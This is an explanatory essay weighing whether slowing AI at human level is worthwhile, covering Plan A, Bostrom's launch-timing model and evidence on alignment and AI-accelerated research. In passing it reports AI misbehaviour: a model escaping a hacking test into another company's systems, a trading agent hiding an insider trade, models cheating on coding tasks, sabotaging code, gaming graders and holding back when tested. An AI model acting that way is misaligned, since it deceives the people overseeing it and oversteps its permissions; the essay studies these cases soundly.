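# Arguments that slowing AI at human level is unnecessary or net harmful

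## What slowing AI at human level would involve

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do any intellectual work a person can do, and then AI that can do it far better. Many researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, think that building the second kind could end in disaster. One proposal for avoiding this is to let AI become about as capable as people, slow or halt its improvement there, and use the systems that exist by then to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

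Critics argue that slowing AI at human level is unnecessary or would do more harm than good. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what kind of slowdown they mean, since people use the word for anything from a six-week delay to an international treaty.

### The gap between human level and superintelligence

Human-level AI matches skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research, without greatly exceeding the best of them. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task. Many writers also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means something close to human-level AI, though they disagree on where it begins.

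Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. In one example from 2026, a model that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test broke out of its test environment and into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, apparently in search of the answer key. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses the case in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026. He worries about later systems that run companies or wars and pursue their goals as single-mindedly as this model pursued a good test score.

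The gap between the two levels matters because it may be short. Today people do most of the thinking that improves AI. Once AI can do that thinking, a company can run many fast copies of its best AI researcher. The copies find improvements, and the improved copies find the next ones sooner. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that human researchers alone would need ten years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If AI researchers cover the first half of the distance five times as fast, it takes one year. If they have by then improved enough to cover the second half twenty times as fast, it takes three months, for a total of fifteen months instead of ten years. People disagree about how large the speedups would be, partly because research also needs computing power for experiments, and adding researchers does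 not by itself add chips. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, with superintelligence probably soon after.

A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast AI capability rises, while existing systems stay in use. A pause is a slowdown in which capability stops rising for a time. In the example above, a rule that held research to its old human pace would restore most of the ten years.

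### Plan A

The most detailed version of the proposal is *AI 2040*, usually called by its subtitle, Plan A. It is a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, and Kokotajlo is one of its six authors. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the plan, it would have arrived in 2030, the same year AI would have caught up with top human experts.

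The plan begins with a deal between the United States and China. The two don't trust each other, so the deal has to hold even if both want to cheat. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027* and did some of the writing for this one, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They would also trace existing chips (the group thinks they could find 98.5% of them) and move them into licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors could check what the other is training.

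In the scenario, AI companies keep training models from the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the top human expert in basically every profession, and AI gets no better for several years. Companies keep making copies and building data centres during this time, and the economy doubles every year. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this is a pause in some sense and in some sense isn't.

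The reason for stopping at this particular level is that Kokotajlo thinks people could still control such systems. A human expert can look at expert-level work and tell whether it is right, which stops being true further up. So the safety of the whole period rests at first on guarding AI that may well be misaligned. The work on alignment then goes through several stages:

- Developers build a system of control. AIs from different companies watch each other's work, and teams of attackers keep trying to get something past the watchers, so that the developers can fix whatever gets through.
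- Researchers look for the flaws that remain, such as a tendency to lie, and change the training until the flaws go away. They also study the models' internal workings to check that an AI which seems honest isn't plotting something. Kokotajlo expects this to produce AIs that are trustworthy in the situations people have tested, with no proof about the others.
- Those AIs, in very large numbers and thinking much faster than people, do the harder research. With luck they arrive at new kinds of AI whose good behaviour someone can prove, or at least understand from the ground up.

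Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be far too short for this, and he isn't sure that human researchers working alone could do it in a decade. If the problem remains unsolved, the plan allows the pause to continue. If the AIs turn out to be trustworthy, governments give them final authority over such things as nuclear weapons in about 2040, while people continue to decide ordinary policy. The move to superintelligence comes after that. Alexander remarks that there would then be no hurry, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, they should have it.

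Plan A also includes measures that do not follow from the idea of slowing down. Companies would publish how they train their best models so that outsiders could check the work and rivals could catch up. The group wants this because it fears that one company or government could own all the strongest AI. Computing power would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal broke down, the race would restart with ten or a hundred times as much. The plan therefore has the two countries destroy any computing power built after signing if the deal fails. To make that threat believable, each country might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or they might put the American centres in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.

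The group puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen, but he argues that the alternatives are worse.

### Stopping now, and banning superintelligence for good

Kokotajlo's group also sketches a version of Plan S ("shut it all down") in which people keep the AI systems they have but nobody may create new ones. Kokotajlo expects such an agreement to break down sooner or later, with the race resuming at full speed and little gained from the delay. He also objects that a secret project would slowly overtake everyone who had stopped, and that the world would miss most of the benefits of human-level AI. These objections are partly guesses about politics, and he says he might support Plan S if it proved easier to agree on and to keep.

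A permanent ban on superintelligence would go further than a slowdown. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would impose such a ban and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Because that definition includes AI that only matches humans, the bill would forbid the systems that Plan A relies on to do the alignment research. The two proposals therefore differ much more than their shared alarm about AI suggests.

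An objection to one of these proposals may not apply to another. The objection that delay gives up the benefits of AI is strongest against stopping now, and weaker against a plan that puts billions of expert-level AIs to work. Misuse, meaning deliberate harm that people cause with AI, is a weaker objection to stopping now, because stopping now leaves fewer capable systems to misuse than spending years spreading human-level AI to everybody would.

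### Who does the slowing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause by who brings them about. He recommends moving quickly until AGI is available and then, if necessary, pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks extra time is most useful at that late stage because researchers can then work with the actual system. Plan A, by contrast, deploys human-level AI widely and holds back only the AI that comes after it.

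A company that is ahead can pause on its own and use up its lead, which is the time a rival would need to match its current capability. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive. It needs no regulator or inspectors, and it can't turn into a permanent ban because it ends when a competitor catches up. The pause would be short, since he puts current leads at a few months, and he says it is unclear who is ahead. Kokotajlo's group lists a similar option, Plan C, which it calls "burn the lead".

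A government moratorium can last longer, possibly too long. It also involves officials, who may add paperwork without reducing the danger, or may exempt the military and so push the work into secret programmes. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to end on time if it grows out of technical judgement than out of a mass movement against AI. A government could instead allow progress whenever a company meets a safety standard, which he considers better in theory but hard to define precisely enough.

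The widest kind is an international prohibition. With good verification it would close the military loophole, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue. That makes it the kind most likely to end in giving up advanced AI altogether, and the enforcement machinery could become oppressive. Development would continue in the least cooperative countries if verification were poor. Bostrom looks more favourably on a smaller measure, in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle. Plan A falls between that and a full prohibition. It needs inspectors for a decade or more, but it lets AI development continue for most of that time, and its goal is superintelligence.

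### Where things stand in December 2026

AI is close enough to human level that people argue about whether it has reached it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that when OpenAI released its model Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Sanders and Casar announced their bill the same day, and on a strict reading it might already have applied to Astra. AI now helps build its successors, though full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved, would be a further step.

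So far, the slowing has come from individual companies giving up some of their own lead. OpenAI disclosed in its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, that in September it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

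OpenAI and Anthropic both want common rules. OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits would loosen as safety techniques improve, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next, though he still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). All of these measures are voluntary or still only proposed. Axios' *First look* (2026) listed a gridlocked Congress and tense US-China relations among the obstacles to a deal with China. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right thing even to people who probably wouldn't listen.

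### Unnecessary or harmful

There are two kinds of objection to slowing down, and they call for different evidence. Some people think a slowdown is unnecessary because the danger is small, or because companies can fix problems as they appear, as they do with other product faults. Others, who may take the danger very seriously, think a slowdown would be harmful. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire even if superintelligence is risky. For instance, work could move to less careful developers, or chips and algorithms could improve during the pause and produce a sudden leap in AI capabilities when it ends.

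A slowdown is worthwhile if the risk it removes outweighs the benefits it delays and the new risks it creates, and both sorts of objection bear on whether it would. It has to be compared with what would happen without it, which nobody in this debate thinks is perfectly safe. AI developers would keep racing without a slowdown, although during one people would keep dying of disease while they waited for the delayed benefits.

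The benefits and harms of a slowdown can be compared in points, where one point is as bad as a 1% chance of catastrophe. The figures here are again invented. If racing ahead carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and five years at human level would halve it, the slowdown removes 10 points of risk. If the slowdown also creates 4 points of new risk from cheating and misuse, and each year of delay does 1 point of harm in lost lives and wealth, its harms total 9 points. The slowdown is then better than racing ahead by 1 point.

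One critic might argue that the original danger was only 10%. Halving it would then remove 5 points of risk while the harms of slowing still totaled 9, so the slowdown would do more harm than good by 4 points. Another critic might accept the 20% but expect so much cheating that the new risk is 8 points rather than 4. The harms would then total 13 against a benefit of 10, a net loss of 3. Both critics oppose the slowdown, but evidence that AI is more dangerous than it looked would answer the first and might not answer the second.

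## Judging whether the danger calls for a slowdown

Anyone who calls a slowdown unnecessary is making a claim about the chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. Suppose again that a slowdown halves that chance, but its new dangers and delayed benefits do as much harm as 9 percentage points of added risk. The slowdown is worthwhile only if half the original chance is more than 9 points, so the chance of catastrophe without it would have to be above 18%.

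Two main arguments support a low estimate of the danger. One is that companies already know how to give AI roughly the right goals. The other is that AI will improve slowly enough past human level for people to fix faults as they turn up. The first has decent evidence for today's models but much less for the stronger ones that people fear. The second became weaker in November 2026.

### Alignment by default

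Alignment by default is the idea that ordinary training produces well-aligned AI without a breakthrough in alignment research. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues for it based on how models behave. The classic fear is that companies reward models for high scores, which only approximate what people want, so models that get better at scoring will drift away from what people want. Garriga-Alonso argues that as companies have intensified this kind of training, models have instead become both smarter and better at doing what their developers intend.

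Much of Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes from experiments that others designed to catch models misbehaving. In one, by the safety group Apollo Research, a trading agent built on ChatGPT gets an illegal insider tip while its managers press it for profits. It makes the trade and covers it up. Garriga-Alonso thinks the agent reasonably guessed that the managers wanted the trade and wanted to be able to deny it. The agent almost never made such trades when its instructions strongly discouraged them, and almost always did when the instructions encouraged them. On his reading, the agent misjudged its orders, and a more capable model should misjudge them less.

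In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, then rewarded the model for answers that the detector passed as honest. The model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, even though the researchers never updated the detector during training and the model could have learned to fool it. Garriga-Alonso also expected far more reward hacking, where a model gets the reward without doing the task, for example by rigging the tests on a piece of code. He thinks each new release does less of it.

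A likely reason for this is that modern models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In the 2010s the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, and nobody knew how to teach human values to a program that had only played Go against itself. A model trained on human writing already captures fairly well what people mean by "helpful" or "harmful", so further training only has to steer it towards the right behaviour. Garriga-Alonso concludes that each aligned model can help supervise the next and that existing tools will probably suffice. He believed this enough to leave his AI safety job in December 2025, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

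Some of Garriga-Alonso's readers replied with counterexamples. One cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks even when the prompt asked it to say if a task was impossible. This counts against the reading of the trading experiment, since clear instructions did not bring the bad behaviour close to zero here. Another reader posted a chat in which ChatGPT invented quotations from a scanned document that it couldn't read. Garriga-Alonso attributed this to unreliability but acknowledged that it shifted his view a little. He later added in a footnote that the whole post was perhaps naive.

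Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Current models are better aligned than he had expected, which makes him hopeful about using trusted but weaker AIs to oversee stronger ones.

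If his estimates covered the whole risk, the slowdown in the example would have gained 11 to 16 points under the old one but would lose 5 to 6.5 points under the new one. However, they cover only extinction. People could survive and still permanently lose control of the future, so the total risk would be higher than 5–8%.

### What weaker models can show about stronger ones

How much a clean record should reassure anyone depends on how likely a badly aligned model would be to produce the same record. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader initially thinks it equally likely that training gives models good goals or only teaches them to behave well, and that a model with good goals would produce the present record 90% of the time. If a model that had only learned to behave well would almost certainly have misbehaved by now, and would produce that record just 10% of the time, the reader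 should end up 90% confident in good goals. But the second model might produce the record 60% of the time, because it is too weak to gain anything by misbehaving or because it can tell when it is being tested. In that case, the reader's confidence in good goals should rise only from 50% to 60%.

Garriga-Alonso answers the point about weakness well by arguing that models too weak to take over are also too weak to hide a plan to do so. They write out their reasoning before they act, people can read it, and nobody has found a model scheming in it to take over the world. He doubts that such thoughts would suddenly begin, since stories about AI takeovers have been in the training data all along. This is a reason to think that a bad model would have given itself away.

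The answer works only while models do their important thinking in writing, and while they act the same whether or not they detect a test. Anthropic is unsure about the second condition. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which explains why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* explains that a model that knows it is in a test might hold back its abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to get lighter monitoring afterwards.

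In October 2026 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the misalignment section of that report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was fairly light, since it relied wholly on Anthropic's own document. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models, as of July, was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment. Limited capability can't carry over to the next model the way good alignment might, because the next model is meant to be more capable.

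The low present risk is a fair argument against stopping AI today, but it is weak evidence about the danger of letting AI advance far past human level, which a slowdown at human level would prevent.

More evidence of AI models misbehaving has also emerged since Garriga-Alonso wrote. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while working as autonomous agents. The Hugging Face break-in happened that summer. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He shares the classic worry that training rewards models for high scores and that they are learning to game the grading.

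These cases are evidence against the idea that such faults lessen on their own as models improve, though none of them shows a model with a long-term plan against people.

Another reason to expect trouble above human level is that experts can no longer reliably check the work. A wrong answer that looks right then earns the same reward as a correct one, so training starts to favour whatever convinces the grader. Models can also do more, and Amodei thinks problems are especially likely as systems become more powerful than humans because they gain so many more ways to hide what they do. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

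Alignment researchers mostly agree that the hard part is still to come. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told Transformer that the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that overseeing systems smarter than people was the crucial untested problem. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety group, said that a lot breaks down once models are far beyond human ability. He added that basic methods for supervising stronger AI with weaker AI had worked better than he expected, so the untested part isn't hopeless. But nobody has yet been able to test these methods on the superhuman AI they are meant for.

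### Whether progress will stay gradual

Imperfect methods may still be good enough if people have time to correct them. Leike argues a company can adjust its safeguards step by step as its models improve. Garriga-Alonso says people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine. He doubts that any one model could leap far ahead of the rest, because new models need huge capital, improve rather slowly during training, and have so far arrived in a smooth sequence.

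The time available to correct flaws makes a large difference. Suppose developers need three months to find a serious flaw in a model, fix it and check the fix. If the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence takes ten years, they get forty rounds of correction. If it takes fifteen months, they get five. And if AI researchers cover the second half of the distance in three months, as in the hypothetical intelligence explosion that shortened ten years to fifteen months, developers get only one round for the strongest and least familiar systems.

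Richard Ngo makes a careful case for the slower climb in *Selective Optimism* (July 2026), one of the critiques that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Ngo worked part-time as a consultant for the AI Futures Project, which asked and paid him to write up his remaining objections to Plan A. His argument starts from a gap between AI's test scores and its effects on the world. He thinks that people shown the scores of today's models ten or twenty years ago would have predicted AIs with enormous political power, or at least the ruin of white-collar employment. Neither had happened by July 2026.

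If high scores have had such modest effects so far, Ngo sees no reason to assume that the next jump in scores will suddenly give someone control of the world. He expects AI companies to gain power gradually. His median guess is that in ten to twenty years, control over AI will matter about as much in world politics as control over the American or Chinese military does now. He calls that extremely rapid by historical standards, though it is much more gradual than the sudden jump that Plan A is meant to prevent.

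He offers three possible explanations for the gap and isn't sure which is right:

- AI models lean on memory more than people do, so they score well on questions that resemble their training data and generalise less than the scores suggest.
- Any large job has slow steps that AI can't yet do, and those steps set the pace for the whole job.
- Clever work often fails to add up. Psychology has had decades of able, hard-working researchers, and Ngo thinks that their results have not built into a solid understanding of the mind. AIs might have the same trouble building on one another's work.

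Kokotajlo replied in the comments that he hadn't accepted the idea of a fast takeoff uncritically. He has published forecasts of AI's effects since 2021 and thinks they have held up well. He overestimated AI persuasion but underestimated other effects, including AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to economic growth. He added that AI companies use AI to speed up their own research, a large real-world effect that Ngo had left out and that Kokotajlo thinks is probably the most important.

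Another commenter questioned the thought experiment itself. The commenter argued that if people in the past had known that AI in mid-2026 could finish software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, they would have predicted close to the roughly $100 billion that AI companies now earn from coding. In the commenter's view, the gap exists only for exam-style tests, which turned out to be easier for fairly narrow systems than anyone had guessed. The obvious reply is that a single system that passes nearly all the old exams isn't narrow by the standards of ten years ago. Forecasters failed to imagine a system that could do so much and still be far from taking over, and they could make the same mistake about the next ten years.

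Kokotajlo's point about research seems to me the decisive one to test.

 

An intelligence explosion could happen even if hospitals and law firms took a decade to adopt AI, because AI companies can use their own systems to develop better ones. Ngo's third explanation bears most directly on this. If the work of many AIs doesn't combine into greater progress, that will be true inside an AI company too.

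### The speed-up inside Anthropic

Evidence on that question came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers spent eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research. They saw no clear obstacle to further progress over the next year, though they had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times.

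Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution. In an exchange in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin listed the figure among the reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety, and Amodei answered that it was ordinary business.

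Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would mean for the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI improves through more computing power and through better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must more than double their pace for total progress to double. Had they supplied half of the earlier progress, they would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
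2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of the work. Getting two to three times the output from the same computing power therefore takes four to nine times the work.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so holding the new pace takes still more. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes each researcher about ten times as productive.

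If that help keeps growing as the models improve, an extrapolation that Cotra herself calls naive gives superintelligence within a year. The tenfold figure rests on a very simple model. She notes that it fits the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff report informally, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence. The staff put little effort into them, and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

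The doubling is also less certain than it sounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors go faster.

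Ngo could fairly object that METR measured progress in test scores, which he distrusts. The finding still weakens his third explanation, because building a better model is a long project with many contributors, and AI's contributions to it do seem to be adding up. It weakens his other two explanations less. Models may be improving twice as fast at things that are easy to test and much more slowly at everything else. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also noted that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So the evidence doesn't establish that an explosion is coming, but it does make it hard to assume ten years without one.

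### What a reader would have to believe

The two arguments can be combined in one calculation. The risk of racing ahead is the chance that present methods fail on AI well beyond human level, multiplied by the chance that, if they fail, nobody fixes the problem before a catastrophe. The figures below are invented, and the last column assumes the same slowdown as before, which halves the risk but has a downside of 9 points.

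| Chance that methods fail | Chance that nobody fixes it in time | Risk of racing ahead | Net value of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 2.5% | −7.75 points |
| 10% | 75% | 7.5% | −5.25 points |
| 40% | 25% | 10% | −4 points |
| 40% | 75% | 30% | +6 points |

A slowdown is worthwhile only to a reader who is pessimistic about both alignment and the speed of AI progress. This gives critics an advantage, because they can be wrong about one of the two and still be right that a slowdown is unnecessary.

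The two quantities tend to move together. When progress is fast, each new model differs more from the last one that people had time to study, so methods that worked on the old model are more likely to fail on the new one. Anthropic concedes that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A reader who takes the November findings seriously should therefore raise both numbers, which means moving towards the bottom row of the table.

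Whether a low estimate of risk counts against a slowdown also depends on its assumptions. Greenblatt has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only with the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Critics can't use that figure to show that coordination is unnecessary, because it assumes coordination. Dalrymple's estimate of 5–8% is better evidence for the critics, since it assumes no further progress on alignment.

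Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is close, says that anyone who disagrees should reject Plan A and say so plainly. Someone who is unsure how fast AI will improve might still accept a limit on the rate. If progress turned out to be gradual, the limit would rarely take effect and would cause little delay, though inspectors would still cost money. Uncertainty about speed is a weaker reason for a complete stop at human level, which would hold AI back for years however fast it would otherwise have improved.

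## Counting the lives lost to delay

In the running example, a five-year slowdown had a downside of 9 points, and 5 of those points were a guess at the value of the lives and wealth lost by waiting. The lives lost are easier to estimate, because the number of people who die each year is well known. The main uncertainty is how many of them superintelligence would save.

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. Bostrom starts from this number in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

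Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, with humanity as the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. A patient with advanced heart disease who refuses a dangerous operation will probably be alive tomorrow, but the disease is likely to kill him within months. The operation might kill him too, but if it works, he gets many more years in better health. Whether and when he should have it depends on how dangerous it is, how fast the disease is progressing and whether a better surgeon is likely to turn up, which in this comparison is what safety research might provide.

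Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call the person-affecting view. Nearly all his results depend on that choice.

### Now or never

In the simplest case, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, he estimates that the average person alive has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. If that risk never rose with age, people would live about 1,400 years on average.

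If the launch kills everyone with probability x, life expectancy is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below about 97%. At a 90% risk of extinction, the average is still 140 years, but each person would face a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of dying now.

Nobody knows whether medicine could extend life this far. Bostrom said on a podcast in November 2026 that a lifespan of 1,200 to 1,400 years might be a conservative lower bound. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence. The argument still holds for much smaller gains. If superintelligence added only 20 years, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 33%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

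In the comments on LessWrong, Bostrom objected to a reader who called the 97% risk "acceptable" on his model. He said the figure is only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and that this simple model ignores a lot of what matters. The figure also refers to extinction, and a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher.

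The result is a serious argument against a permanent ban, but a much weaker one against a slowdown. If people wait five years and then go ahead, only those who die during the wait lose their chance at the 1,400 years.

### How long to wait

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and safety work halves the remaining risk every year, which Bostrom would call a 50% rate of safety progress. The first year of waiting lowers the risk from 20% to 10%, but some people die that year whom a successful launch would have saved. Bostrom sets the death rate at one in forty, or 2.5% a year, to match an average of 40 years of life remaining, so the loss is about 2 points. The second year removes 5 points of risk and the third removes 2.5, with a similar loss from deaths each year. The fourth would remove only 1.25 points, which is less than the loss, so the best time to launch is sometime in the third year.

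To find the exact moment, Bostrom uses these quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1400.
- p₀ is the risk of extinction if launch happened today.
- g is the rate of safety progress, and r = −ln(1 − g) is the same rate in continuous form. After t years the risk has fallen to p₀e^(−rt).

The average number of years that people can expect if launch comes at time t is then:

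E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The first term is the life they get while they wait. The second is the share of people who survive the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting pays as long as E(t) is still rising. Setting its slope to zero and cancelling what appears in every term leaves:

p₀e^(−rt) × (m₀ + r) = m₀ − m₁

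The left side contains the risk at the moment of launch. Solving for that risk, and then for the time it takes to get there, gives:

stopping risk = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

best wait = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

So the rule is to wait until the risk has fallen to a fixed level and then launch. The starting risk affects how long that takes, but not the level. If the risk is already below that level, it is best to launch immediately.

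If safety progress is 50% a year, r is 0.693 and the stopping risk is 0.0243/0.718, or 3.4%. A starting risk of 20% takes 2.6 years to fall that far. If progress is 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the stopping risk is 18.6%. A starting risk of 50% then justifies a wait of 9.4 years, while a starting risk of 20% justifies a wait of only 8 months.

Launching with nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone sounds mad. The reason it comes out as optimal is that one more year at that point would remove just 1.9 points of risk, while 2.5% of people died waiting for a launch that had an 81% chance of saving them. When safety work goes slower still, the rule gets more extreme. At 1% a year the stopping risk is 69%, so with a 50% chance of extinction the best wait is zero, because waiting accomplishes so little. Very fast progress shortens the wait as well, since the risk soon falls to the stopping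 level. The longest waits come from high initial risk combined with slow but useful progress. (For a 95% risk and 1% progress Bostrom's table has 14.3 years, which a reader who recomputed it found should be 31.4.)

The 1,400-year figure is arbitrary, as some readers complained, but it hardly affects the timing. If people lived forever after a successful launch, the stopping risk at 50% progress would be 3.5% instead of 3.4%, and the best wait would be about two weeks shorter.

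### The death rate is too high

The death rate in the formula matters much more. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. That is 0.76%, less than a third of the 2.5% that Bostrom uses.

Both rates fit an average of 40 years remaining, because deaths can be timed differently and still give the same average. With a constant 2.5% annual death rate, a child is as likely to die this year as a ninety-year-old, so many people die very soon and a few live for well over a century. In reality, most deaths come late in life. Most people alive today won't die for decades, and they lose nothing if superintelligence comes a few years later.

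The now-or-never result still holds because it depends only on the average. The timing result has to change because the lives lost to an extra year of waiting are those of the people who die in that year, regardless of how many die thirty years later. Repeating the derivation with a death rate that varies over time gives the same stopping rule, with m₀ replaced by the death rate at the moment of decision. At 50% progress, the stopping risk is then (0.0076 − 0.0007)/(0.0076 + 0.693), or just under 1%, and the wait increases from 2.6 to 4.3 years.

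| Starting risk | Safety progress per year | Best wait at a 2.5% death rate | Best wait at 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |

The last two waits are somewhat too long, because people alive today will be older by then and will die at a higher rate. At a death rate of 1%, the 11 years would shrink to about 9, and at 1.2%, the 20 years would shrink to about 16. If babies born during the wait count once they exist, they would lengthen these estimates by keeping the average death rate down.

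Bostrom's broad pattern still holds. When safety work progresses quickly, waiting a few years is enough even if the starting risk is high. But when progress is slow, some cases where he finds little or no reason to wait become waits of many years. With a 50% starting risk and 1% progress, for example, the stopping risk drops from 69% to 39%, so launching at once is no longer best.

### What a year of delay has to buy

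If superintelligence would save everyone, a year's delay would mean the deaths of 0.76% of the people alive, which is the annual death rate. A 0.76% chance of extinction means the same number of deaths on average. So a year's delay prevents as many deaths as it causes, on average, if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points.

To offset the lives lost to delay, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would have to remove between about 0.12 and 0.19 percentage points of risk each time, if it delayed superintelligence by that much. Anthropic's six-week delay would have to remove about 0.09 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% or more would only have to believe that six weeks of safety work removes a hundredth of it.

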